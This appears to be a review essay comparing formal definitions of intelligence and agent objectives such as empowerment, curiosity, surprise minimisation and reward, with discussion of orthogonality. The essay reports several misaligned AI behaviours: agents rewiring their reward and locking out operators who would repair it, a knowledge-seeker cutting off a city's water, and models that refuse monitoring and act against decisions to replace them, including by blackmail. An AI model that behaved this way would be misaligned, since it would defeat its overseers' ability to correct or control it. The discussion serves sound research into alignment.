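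One could reply that a sensible agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting. Somebody must then decide which differences between states matter, and under Taylor's definition this decision affects which agents are intelligent.

Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by comparing sets of options. He assumes only that the process generating final goals favours no outcome in advance, excludes no broad range of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Given two positions, an agent with such goals is more likely than not to choose the one that has all the other's options and some new ones. This gives some support to Taylor's list. A living agent can still let events take their course, which is the only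 option a dead one has, and an agent that receives free information can ignore it.

Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can then predict what such agents will tend to prefer. A small case of his proof has four possible outcomes:

- In position A, the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the others has a probability of 1/3.
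- In position B, the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, can expect a value of 1 in position A and 5/6 in position B. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, can expect 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. Which position most agents would find more useful depends on how common each kind of agent is. Comparing an agent that achieves A with one that achieves B under Taylor's definition requires the same information.

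The top of the scale has no such ambiguity. The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power, is at least as good as anything else for every final goal. A machine whose goal was the highest score on Taylor's definition would therefore have a clear target.

Thorstad points out that agents do not always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This gives good reason to doubt that every intelligent machine would seek power over people. It also counts against Taylor's definition, under which a successful robber would be more intelligent than an equally able person with scruples. A machine whose only final goal was to score well on that definition would have no scruples to weigh against the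 money.

A reader of Taylor's proposal objected that it provides a measure of intelligence but not a definition, because instrumental goals only make sense for an agent that acts more than once. A system that answers a single mathematics question has no later actions to prepare for, yet it can answer well or badly. Taylor replied that tasks with many steps matter more, since inventing a technology takes many steps. Grading single answers by accuracy would make a system that deliberately answered wrongly look stupid, so single answers are hard to score fairly. But the definition still provides no way to score them.

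### Right action by precedent

*A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence* models intelligent behaviour on common law, where judges decide new cases by following earlier ones. According to the essay, any goal people program into a machine captures only part of what made past behaviour right, so the machine should use the behaviour itself as its guide. The essay therefore defines intelligent behaviour as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of right action.

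ACI defines "the same thing" through Solomonoff induction. Let *A* be a record of right actions and the observations that accompanied them, and let *B* be a possible continuation. The probability that *B* is right is

*P*(*B* is right | *A*) = *M*(*AB*) / *M*(*A*)

where *M*(*x*) is the probability of the sequence *x* averaged over all computable hypotheses, with a weight of 2^(−length) for each.

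Suppose a gardener has shown a robot how to water two flower beds, one each day, in the order left, right, left, right. The robot considers only three rules, to keep the sum short. The last three columns are in units of 1/256.

| Rule | Length | Weight | Probability of the examples | Support after the examples | Support for left next | Support for right next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
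| Toss a coin each day | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate for four days, then always water the right bed | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **11** | **9** | **2** |

Watering the left bed is therefore correct with a probability of 9/11, about 82 per cent. On a reference machine where "alternate" takes 8 bits and the third rule takes 5, the right bed gets 82 per cent instead. More examples would settle that disagreement, but they can never settle one between rules that differ only in situations the examples do not cover, which are the situations where the robot needs guidance.

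In *Beyond Rewards and Values*, the first of the essays, the agent picks a rule at random according to its probability, so this robot would water the right bed again about 18 per cent of the time. In *ACI #3: The Origin of Goals and Utility*, the agent's goal is instead the most probable continuation. But the agent then has a separate goal for every future moment, and *ACI #3* concedes that compromising between them would be difficult.

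A continuation can also be improbable without being wrong. If the robot's record includes ten days of unpredictable weather, with rain and sunshine equally likely, any particular run of weather has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, however well the robot waters. An agent that sought probable futures would therefore have a reason to prefer monotonous surroundings. Theories on which agents minimise surprise have the same difficulty.

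*ACI #3* tries to connect probability with rightness by adding a mark to the record at each step, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The utility of a future is the probability that its final mark is 1. But every example is right, so every mark is 1, and the simplest program that predicts the marks prints 1 whatever the agent does. The essay argues that a carefree world, where everything is right, would probably have simple precedents, so complicated precedents suggest that some actions are wrong. This is weak evidence, since people have plenty of complicated habits that don't matter.

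There is also a gap in the proof that the most probable future is the most likely to be right. The proof accounts for the marks by subtracting a fixed amount from each future's probability, but extra program length divides a probability by a fixed factor. These factors cancel, so every future is equally likely to be right.

### Would an imitator over-optimise?

According to ACI, no superintelligence would maximise this probability regardless of the consequences, because the consequences are part of the continuation. A future in which the robot diverts a city's water supply to keep two flower beds moist looks nothing like the gardener's four days, so it would get a low score.

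Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a result that limits this protection. For the rule "alternate", there is a second rule that alternates until something unprecedented happens, then pursues some goal as effectively as possible. If the second rule takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the first rule's weight. The gardener's examples can't reduce that share, because the two rules agree until the new event occurs. The second rule stays short even if it produces elaborate behaviour, because a program that searches for the best action doesn't have to list the actions it will find.

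The author is therefore right that the formula makes ruthless optimisation improbable. An agent that picked rules at random would rarely optimise ruthlessly. The danger is much greater if somebody adds another objective, as Cohen and colleagues assume. Their agent maximises a reward but is penalised for behaving differently from an imitator of trusted people. After a simple unprecedented event, the total penalty for near-optimal pursuit of the reward over the agent's whole lifetime is only about as many bits as it takes to write the extra rule. More examples do little to increase this penalty, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

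Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model in this way. The model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which would in theory avoid the problem.

Someone using ACI would be tempted to add an objective, since an agent that only follows precedent has no obvious reason to do better than its examples. *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, a later essay that its author has since rewritten, acknowledges this concern but defers answering it.

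### Choosing the examples

*Beyond Rewards and Values* describes how an ACI agent could learn to make paperclips. People first operate a robot that buys or legally extracts its materials, maintains itself and obeys local laws. The agent learns from a recording of this operation, then works alone for a while. People then judge its actions and keep only the right ones as new examples.

The essay describes two possible problems. The agent might have learned to avoid punishment when its operators wanted it to obey the law, and the two policies look the same until it can outwit the police. It might also invent tiny machines that make paperclips faster and transform society. The examples would not show how far people should regulate such machines, so people would have to decide.

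A commenter on the essay objected that ACI relies on a caretaker to decide which examples to teach the agent and when. If the caretaker is another AI, it must also have learned what is right from somewhere, and the same problem arises for its own teacher. The author replied that natural selection takes the caretaker's place. It removed the organisms that behaved wrongly, so a living creature inherits a record of right actions. *A Failed Approach* describes natural selection as a sieve and claims that this lets ACI get round the gap between what is and what ought to be.

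Another commenter pointed out that extinctions have precedents too. The author replied that no ancestor of a living organism died before reproducing. This is true, but it doesn't show that everything those ancestors did was right. One may have eaten a poisonous berry and recovered, and another may have raised a large family by robbing the neighbours. Natural selection removes only what prevents reproduction, so calling everything else right makes reproduction the standard. *Beyond Rewards and Values* also makes an exception for domesticated organisms, for which people decide what is right. A machine that people build and train has far more in common with a farm animal than with a wild one, so its standard would come from whoever chose the examples.

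### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a physical efficiency:

χ = *W* / *I*

Intelligence here is the ratio *W*/*I*, where *W* is the work that an agent brings about in its environment and *I* is the information it processes irreversibly, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Processing is irreversible when it merges distinct states, as when a computer erases its memory, and by Landauer's principle this uses at least a certain amount of energy. A controller that brings about 600 joules of work while erasing 10 nats has an intelligence of 60 joules per nat. One that brings about 2,000 joules while erasing 100 nats has an intelligence of 20 joules per nat.

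Fagan subtracts whatever would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, so an agent gets no credit for an avalanche it only watched. The definition applies equally to brains and computer chips and mentions neither rewards nor examples. However, it calls the work "goal-directed", and the equations show that the definition depends heavily on that term.

When no goal is named, *W* is the extra dissipation the agent causes, where dissipation is the irreversible running down of energy and other stored resources. A camper who drops a match in a dry forest processes very little information and causes enormous dissipation, so the camper would rank among the most intelligent agents in the region. A firefighter who puts the fire out prevents dissipation and so gets a negative score.

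Fagan's remedy is a mathematical operator that keeps only the part of the work relevant to a goal *G*. If *G* is to save the forest, the firefighter's score becomes positive and the camper's does not. But somebody has to supply *G*, so Fagan describes intelligence as efficiency at work that serves "externally specified goals". The observer also has to decide where the agent ends and which of its internal distinctions count as information. Fagan recommends the boundary and description that maximise the agent's efficiency, but that efficiency also depends on *G*.

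### Results on the six tests

| Test | Taylor | ACI | Fagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden goal | Partly | No | No |
| One answer in every case | No | No | No |
| No arbitrary conventions | No | No | No |
| Works with limited resources | Yes | No | Yes |
| No trick satisfies it | No | No | No |
| Acceptable as a goal | No | Partly | No |

Taylor's definition partly passes the first test because it spreads its preference over many final goals, although it still favours patient and expansive ones. It passes the fourth because an observer can compare how much energy or information real machines acquire. It fails the fifth because an agent can collect useful things and never use them. Thorstad describes a system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

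Fagan's definition handles limited resources by counting their efficient use as part of intelligence, but it gives no finite score to an agent that erases nothing. It might pass the last test if *G* is well chosen, but that would be due to the choice of *G* rather than the definition.

ACI fails the fourth test because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. *ACI #3* proposes a restricted version for real machines and acknowledges that better performance would change the agent's estimate of its utility function. A hardware upgrade could therefore change a robot's judgement of what is right, even if the robot has seen no new examples.

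The result of the last test depends largely on the examples and on how far the agent has moved beyond them. A robot that had watched careful, law-abiding people make paperclips would probably make them in much the same way in a similar factory. It would be least reliable after inventing something its teachers had never seen, and the people judging its work might not know what was right then either.

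## Making the definition the agent's objective

Suppose a machine must enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. It already knows how each room works.

- Room A never changes. It gives a reward of 1 in every round.
- Room B has eight states. The machine picks one in each round and gets a reward of 0.5 whichever it picks.
- Room C shows one of eight images at random in each round, whatever the machine does. It gives no reward.

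The best room depends on what the machine maximises or minimises.

| Objective | Room A | Room B | Room C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reward per round | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Most empowerment | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | B |
| Most unpredictable observations | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | C |
| Least surprise | 0 bits | 0 bits in a fixed state | 3 bits | A or B |

A reward maximiser such as AIXI enters A. A machine that maximises empowerment, the amount of information its actions can transmit to its own later observations, enters B, because only there do its actions affect what it sees. A free choice among eight states gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A machine whose objective is to make its observations unpredictable enters C. It could predict what it would see in B because it picks the state itself, unless it picked by rolling dice, in which case B would tie with C. A machine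 that minimises surprise avoids C, but staying in A and staying in one fixed state of B meet its objective equally well.

All four machines have the same information and none makes a mistake. An agent that followed Algorithmic Common Intelligence would repeat examples of right action, so it would enter whichever room its examples favoured.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 while looking for something an organism could pursue when it had no pressing need. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) points out that sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all increase what their owner can do. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule of thumb when they prefer positions that leave them many legal moves. Empowerment is meant to measure how much any agent can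 do, using the same units for all agents.

The formula, as *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives it for *n* rounds, is

*E* = max *I*(*S*ₜ₊ₙ ; *A*ₜ, *A*ₜ₊₁, …, *A*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

The *A*s are the agent's actions and *S* is what its sensors show afterwards. *I* is mutual information, the uncertainty in bits about *S* before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows them. In room B this is 3 − 0 = 3 bits, and in room C it is 3 − 3 = 0. The "max" is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so the formula describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about.

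In the middle of a large open grid, an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions each round can reach 61 squares in five rounds. Its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. In a corner of the same grid it can reach only 21 squares, so its empowerment is about 4.4 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves the corner, even though nothing in the middle is useful to it.

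Klyubin and colleagues also tried a standard problem from control theory. A cart runs along a level track with a pole hinged to its top, and the controller can push the cart either way. Engineers normally give the controller the objective of keeping the pole upright. Here its only objective was to maximise empowerment, and it balanced the pole. Empowerment is higher when the pole is nearly upright because small pushes then lead to very different outcomes, whereas a fallen pole stays down whatever the cart does.

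*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) compares being empowered with owning a corkscrew. Most people would rather have one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how it would affect their lives. An agent with zero empowerment cannot make any difference that it can perceive. Salge and colleagues treat this as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment tries to stay alive without being told to. They present empowerment as a stand-in for evolutionary fitness, but say the evidence for this is not yet conclusive.

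Empowerment is incomplete as a final goal because it gives an agent no reason to use its options except to gain more. The machine in room B can choose among eight states but has no reason to prefer one, since each leaves it with the same eight options in the next round. A person collects options in order to use some of them. An empowerment maximiser would buy a corkscrew but open the bottle only if that led to more options.

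The designer also has to decide what counts as an option. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a chosen "sensor" selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. Suppose the eight states of room B differ only in colour, and the machine's camera can only tell light colours from dark ones. Room B then has 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment also depends on the number of rounds considered. A corridor that takes three rounds to cross and opens into a hall with 64 states has no empowerment over one round and 6 bits over four.

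The definition is also easy to satisfy with a trick. Five rounds on the grid allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, so they transmit only 5.9 bits. If the agent carried a screen that displayed its last five moves, every sequence would produce a different picture and its empowerment would rise to 11.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore choose such a screen over much of what it could do in the world.

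### Causal entropy

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related quantity in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). Their agent doesn't calculate which states its actions can reach. A force pushes it towards places from which many different futures are possible:

*F* = *T* · ∇*S*(*X*, τ)

*S* is the entropy of all the paths the system might take from state *X* over a period τ, ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force. In simulations, a particle in a box drifted to the centre, and a cart swung up its pole and kept it upright. In another, one disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube that the first disk could not enter. Two disks also pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach.

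The results are striking for such a short formula, but they came from small simulations in which the experimenters had chosen what could move and how. The equation doesn't distinguish variety that an agent controls from variety that it doesn't. If random images count as different futures, room C has as much entropy as room B, and the force gives no reason to choose between them. Salge and colleagues regard causal entropy as a simpler and less specific forerunner of empowerment. They add that it would follow from physics only if someone could derive the principle that systems maximise their production of entropy, and that attempts to derive that principle had failed.

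### Curiosity and knowledge

Empowerment assumes that the agent knows how its surroundings work. According to Salge and colleagues, an agent that maximises empowerment has no incentive to learn more if its empowerment is already high, even if it knows little. Curiosity is meant to make an agent explore, and its simplest version rewards the agent for failed predictions. If the agent gave probability *q* to what it then observed, the reward is −log₂ *q*. The reward is 0 for an observation it had thought certain and 3 bits for one it had given a probability of 1/8.

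The machine receives a reward of 3 bits in Room C every round, even after it has learned all there is to learn. Machine-learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues demonstrated it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their agents played many video games well with prediction error as their only reward. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent became much slower at finding the goal.

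A small change to the formula determines whether an agent falls for this. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines curiosity as the divergence between the true probabilities *p* and the agent's predictions *q*, but writes it as −Σ *p* log *q*, which is the cross-entropy. In room C, the cross-entropy stays at 3 bits even when a machine's predictions are as good as possible. The actual divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), falls to zero once *q* equals *p*. The two agree if only one outcome is possible, so a designer who tested them in predictable surroundings would see no difference.

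Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, an early model, avoids the trap by rewarding an agent for learning, so neither complete predictability nor complete randomness earns a reward. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents apply the idea to agents like AIXI, with a universal prior in place of a learned model. In the original versions, the agent prefers histories to which it had assigned a low probability. This works well in deterministic environments, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one observation, so an observation with a probability of 1/8 eliminates seven eighths of the agent's hypotheses by weight. In room C, however, every history of ten images has a probability of about one in a billion, so the agent stays and learns nothing. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter later rewarded the agent for information gained instead of improbability.

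Suppose the machine gives equal odds to two theories of room C, that the images are random and that the room always shows a picture of a horse. Before it looks, it expects 2.22 bits of surprise. On average, 1.5 of those bits would remain even if it knew which theory was right, so it expects to gain about 0.72 bits of knowledge. If it sees a tree, it knows that the images are random and can learn nothing more from the room.

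This objective has some appeal because it is hard to satisfy by a trick and scientists have something like it. But a machine with no other objective would place no limit on its experiments. For example, nobody knows exactly how a city would react if its water stopped for a month, so a knowledge-seeking machine that could cut off the water would have a reason to do it.

### Surprise and the dark room

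Some theories of living things reverse curiosity: the organism tries to reduce surprise instead of seeking it. In active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, an organism survives by staying within a narrow range of conditions, and anything outside that range counts as surprising. The organism can reduce surprise by correcting its beliefs or by changing the world to match them. Kapelko presents this account as background to two drives, curiosity and empowerment, and calls the formal grounds for combining them "rather weak".

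The obvious objection is that an agent can avoid surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. In the three-room example, it stays forever in A or in one fixed state of B. Salge and colleagues note the same tendency in homeokinesis, a related method in which an agent favours whatever its model predicts well. They say that the method's designers have to add something to keep behaviour varied.

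Friston replies that animals do not expect to sit in the dark. Evolution has given them models in which they eat, move about and meet others of their kind, so a dark room would surprise them more every hour. This is a good answer for animals, but a machine's expectations have to be written by somebody. Suppose a designer sets the machine's expectations so that state five of room B has a probability of 0.9 and room A has only 0.05. State five then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and room A has 4.3, so the machine goes to state five, just as it would if the designer had made state five its goal.

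An agent could instead maximise predictive information, which is the information its past contains about its future. Room A has none because there is nothing to predict, and room C has none because past images don't help predict the next one. In room B, a machine that cycled through the eight states in a fixed order would reach 3 bits over a long run. It would enter the same room as the empowerment maximiser, but it would keep cycling through the states, while the empowerment maximiser would have no reason to move once inside.

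### Seizing the reward

The machine that maximises reward goes where its designer put the largest reward, so it looks the most sensible of the group. But its goal is the reward itself, and going to that room is only one way to get it. Suppose it gets 0.5 a round for working in B, and discovers that if it spends ten rounds rewiring, with no reward during that time, it can then set its own reward to 1 a round. After *n* rounds, working in B has yielded a total of *n*/2 and rewiring has yielded *n* − 10. Rewiring yields more after twenty rounds, so the machine will rewire if it expects to run for longer than that.

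An agent that has rewired its reward signal has a motive to stop anyone from repairing it. If its operators have a 1 per cent chance of noticing in each round, the agent can expect about a hundred rounds at full reward before they fix the wiring. If it uses five rounds to lock them out, it could secure thousands of rounds at full reward.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to alter its observations before it receives them. A reward maximiser sets the box to show the highest reward. After that, it acts only to protect its code from damage, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations can set the box to show that it has reached the goal, and an agent rewarded for correct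 predictions can make its observations trivial to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has generated itself.

The argument applies to agents that plan for future reward and can work out where it comes from. A system trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else, such as the tasks that were rewarded. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to define a planning agent's goal as reward, but a weaker basis for predicting what any particular trained system will do. An empowerment maximiser would also favour the delusion box, which is an improved version of the screen that displays its last five moves.

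### Maximising a person's empowerment

A machine that maximises its own empowerment has an incentive to gather resources and keep control of them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that it should maximise someone else's empowerment instead. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which nobody knows how to state precisely. Their robot protects a person's empowerment, since injury, imprisonment and death all reduce what a person can do. It maintains its own empowerment so that it keeps working. It also preserves the person's influence over it, in place of obedience.

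Under this proposal, an assistant doesn't have to infer what people want from their behaviour. If it opens doors and clears paths, it is useful whichever way a person is going. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea with a coding assistant trained to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Eighteen programmers compared it with a strong conventional assistant and preferred it 78 per cent of the time. It made fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. The study was small, but writing code suits the method because programmers can ignore suggestions they don't like.

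People don't always want more options, though. Someone who signs a lease, gets married or asks a friend to hide the cigarettes gives up options on purpose. If a person would be happiest in room A but has no empowerment there, an assistant with this objective would still keep them in room B.

In practice, many of these assistants maximise a simpler quantity that omits the "max" and measures the information that people's actual choices transmit. This gives a lower value for anyone with a strong preference. A person who picks state three of room B nine times out of ten, and one of the others the rest of the time, has 3 bits of empowerment by the original formula but about 0.75 by the simpler one. A person who chose uniformly at random would have the full 3 bits by either formula. An assistant able to influence its user's habits would therefore have an incentive to make the user's choices more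 random.

Giving one person more options may leave others with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager. If it holds six of eight rooms, a colleague's choice falls from 3 bits to 1. They tested how often this happens in a simulated world of 25 squares containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each head for a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps, using the simpler measure, and gave it no information about the bystander's empowerment. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was when the assistant acted at random.

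They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and acted on it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
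| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the run. In another layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander because its movements got in the way of their plans. The empowerment maximisers had less reason to freeze it, since they assumed the bystander would wander about when they calculated the user's options.

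On this evidence, an assistant that maximises its user's empowerment is less dangerous to third parties than one that pursues the user's goal, at least when the assistant is powerful, but it still harms them in a quarter to a half of cases. These figures have two limitations. They count any fall in empowerment as harm, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost empowerment but not how much. The simulated people also never learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it.

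One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new one increased it in 52 per cent of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their goals significantly less often. A designer who uses empowerment to avoid judging what people want would still have to judge whose options matter more. Yang and colleagues counted the two people equally, but they say there is no ground truth about whom to put first, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

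### Rational excellence as the goal

All these objectives are formulas, but two studies from June 2026 tried giving a language model a goal of this kind in words. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, wrote a "constitution" of ten articles based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. It requires the model to govern itself by reason, judge every instruction, and refuse to degrade itself. The last article makes excellent reasoning the AI's own ultimate good, with helping others as "the arena of this excellence, not its substitute."

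For comparison, the researchers wrote a "Subordinate" constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, in which people set all the ends and the AI carries them out. They also used a "Generic" one with instructions to give helpful and harmless answers. They followed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the constitution and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. They did this with three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large.

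The model's answers to requests for help with crimes were much the same under each constitution, but its answers to questions about the AI itself differed. When asked whether it was happy for people to monitor everything it did, the model rewriting under the Virtuous constitution declined, saying that monitoring would undermine its integrity. Under the Subordinate constitution, it welcomed the supervision.

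Del Pinal and colleagues then measured two kinds of risk. Three tests covered conduct that could threaten humanity in a very powerful AI:

- The model said whether it would endorse each of 779 statements about matters such as power, oversight and self-improvement.
- In fifty role-played scenarios, another model pressed it for up to ten turns to give up something, such as computing power or the authority to act alone. A judge scored its resistance from 1 to 10.
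- In 240 scenarios it read office emails announcing a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it, and the researchers recorded how often it acted against the decision.

Two further tests covered ordinary misuse. The table compares the results for Qwen after the larger amount of training with those for a control trained only to be helpful. Higher figures mean more risk.

| Test | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
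|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers to the statements | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| Resistance under pressure, out of 10 | 4.83 | 5.95 | 3.85 |
| Acted against a decision | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Complied with harmful requests | 11.1% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Authorised a harmful act at work | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |

The Virtuous model is clearly harder to control than the Subordinate one and much harder to misuse, which supports the trade-off that Del Pinal and colleagues describe. But most of the gap between the two constitutions comes from the behaviour that subordination removes, so the results don't show that pursuing rational excellence made the model dangerous. The control model, which had no constitution, gave almost the same results as the Virtuous model on two of the three tests of control. On Mistral-Large, it did worse than the Virtuous model on both tests the researchers ran, with 60.3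 per cent risky answers compared with 51.1, and 51.6 per cent acting against decisions compared with 42.5.

Two results give better evidence of a harmful effect. Under pressure, the Virtuous version of Qwen resisted more than the control, most of all when someone tried to talk it out of a position it had good reasons to hold (6.75 against 4.10). In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a thousand more examples to a Mistral-7B model that already had the Generic training. Risky answers rose from 32.3 to 52.9 per cent with Virtuous examples and to 36.6 per cent with more Generic ones, but fell to 14.6 per cent with Subordinate ones. Under a stricter reading of the answers, the rise from Virtuous examples was smaller, from 45.8 to 54.8 per cent. A quarter of the added examples were about power and oversight, so the model had practised the kind of answer that the test counted as risky. Among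 models trained without such questions, the Virtuous one gave 48.8 per cent risky answers after the most training and the Generic one 44.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tests also define risk very broadly. They count wanting to be more creative as a risk, along with failing to agree that medical professionals usually know best about medical matters. On the medical question, one Virtuous model replied that professionals' views deserve consideration but truth should be the guide. In the office scenarios, asking for a decision to be reconsidered counts as acting against it, as does blackmail. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure the AI's ultimate goals and that a very capable Virtuous AI might well let people flourish, but they worry that the choice would no longer be entirely up to people.

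A companion study suggests that a model can acquire such a character from training that doesn't mention it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B on a thousand examples written under one of four constitutions: the Virtuous one, the Subordinate one, one based on consequences and one based on duties. Half the examples were ordinary helpful answers and half were refusals of harmful requests. The Virtuous model was the safest of the four on harmful requests. It was also the least willing to defer to authorities, although none of its training examples were about deference. When the safety examples covered only harassment, the consequence-based model was safest, so the ranking depends on the training data. The study used one small model, which already tended to agree with virtue ethics before this training.

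Neither study shows what an AI would do if excellent reasoning were its only goal. The ten articles also require honesty, fairness and a sense of proportion, and Aristotle's readers have always disagreed about how far these follow from reason. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn came closer to finding out when they replaced the articles with a single instruction, such as "Be virtuous." The resulting Qwen model gave risky answers 47.4 per cent of the time and authorised harmful acts in 8.7 per cent of cases, much like the model with the full constitution. Its idea of virtue could only have come from what it had already learned from human writing.

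## Whether intelligence can tell an agent what to want

A language model told to be virtuous can draw on what people have written about virtue. An agent that had only a definition of intelligence would have much less guidance. If the definition were exact, computable and free of arbitrary choices, the agent could tell how intelligent it was and how to become more so. It would still need a reason to care about being intelligent, and its designer would need a reason to give it that goal.

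### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the best-known argument that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. Its *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks such an agent would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is so simple.

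The thesis relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, which Bostrom uses to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday, although he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly, for example by always getting his dental appointments moved to a Tuesday.

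A highly intelligent agent might not act morally, though many people expect that it would discover what is right and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was correct, discovering what is right would not be enough to make the agent do it. Even if he was wrong, the agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty that people use to grasp moral facts.

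An agent also has a reason to keep the goal it starts with. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it adopts kindness instead. It compares these futures by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal, even if it understands kindness perfectly. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify the change, if this brought it better deals. But Dung predicts in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement.

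Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can hardly function. Armstrong sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. For the remaining goals, AIXI shows that the thesis holds in theory, because the same agent will pursue whatever brings it reward.

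Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for agents that could exist in the real world must believe that there is some goal *G* that no efficient machine could have. On that view, a society would fail to build such a machine even if it tried for a million years under threat of destruction. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Even a human society that badly wanted *G* could not pursue it effectively, which is hard to believe given the range of things people have pursued.

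Armstrong sets aside some goals, including the goal of becoming more intelligent. A highly intelligent agent could obviously have this goal, so the question is whether anything favours it over other goals.

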